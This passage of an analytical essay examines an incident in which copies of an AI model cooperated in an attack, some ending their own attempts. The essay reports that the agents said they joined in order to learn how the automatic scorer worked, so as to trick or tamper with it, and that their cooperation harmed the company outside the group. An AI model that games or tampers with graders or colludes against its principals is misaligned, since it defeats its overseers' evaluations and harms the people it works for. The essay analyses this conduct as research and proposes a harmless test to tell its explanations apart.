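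An agent that ends its own attempt gives up something it was working for, unlike one that gives away imaginary money, but this still isn't good evidence that it cares about the other agents. Most of the activity came from copies of a single internal model with similar tasks, so an agent could have treated the group's success as its own goal or cooperated out of habit. When agents explained in their reasoning why they joined the attack, their most common reason was to learn about the workings of the automatic scorer, which Greenblatt says they wanted to trick or tamper with. Much of the cooperation therefore looks instrumental, although these explanations are self-reports.

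The incident is stronger evidence about how far any concern extended. Agents can help one another extensively, even to their own disadvantage, while harming someone outside the group, so their cooperation is almost no evidence of inclusive concern. The incident doesn't prove that the agents gave the company's interests no weight. They may have given those interests a little weight but given more to passing the test, and some may not have understood the harm. To distinguish these possibilities, a tester would need a harmless simulation in which the agents know what the outsider stands to lose and can reach the same goal just as easily without causing that loss.
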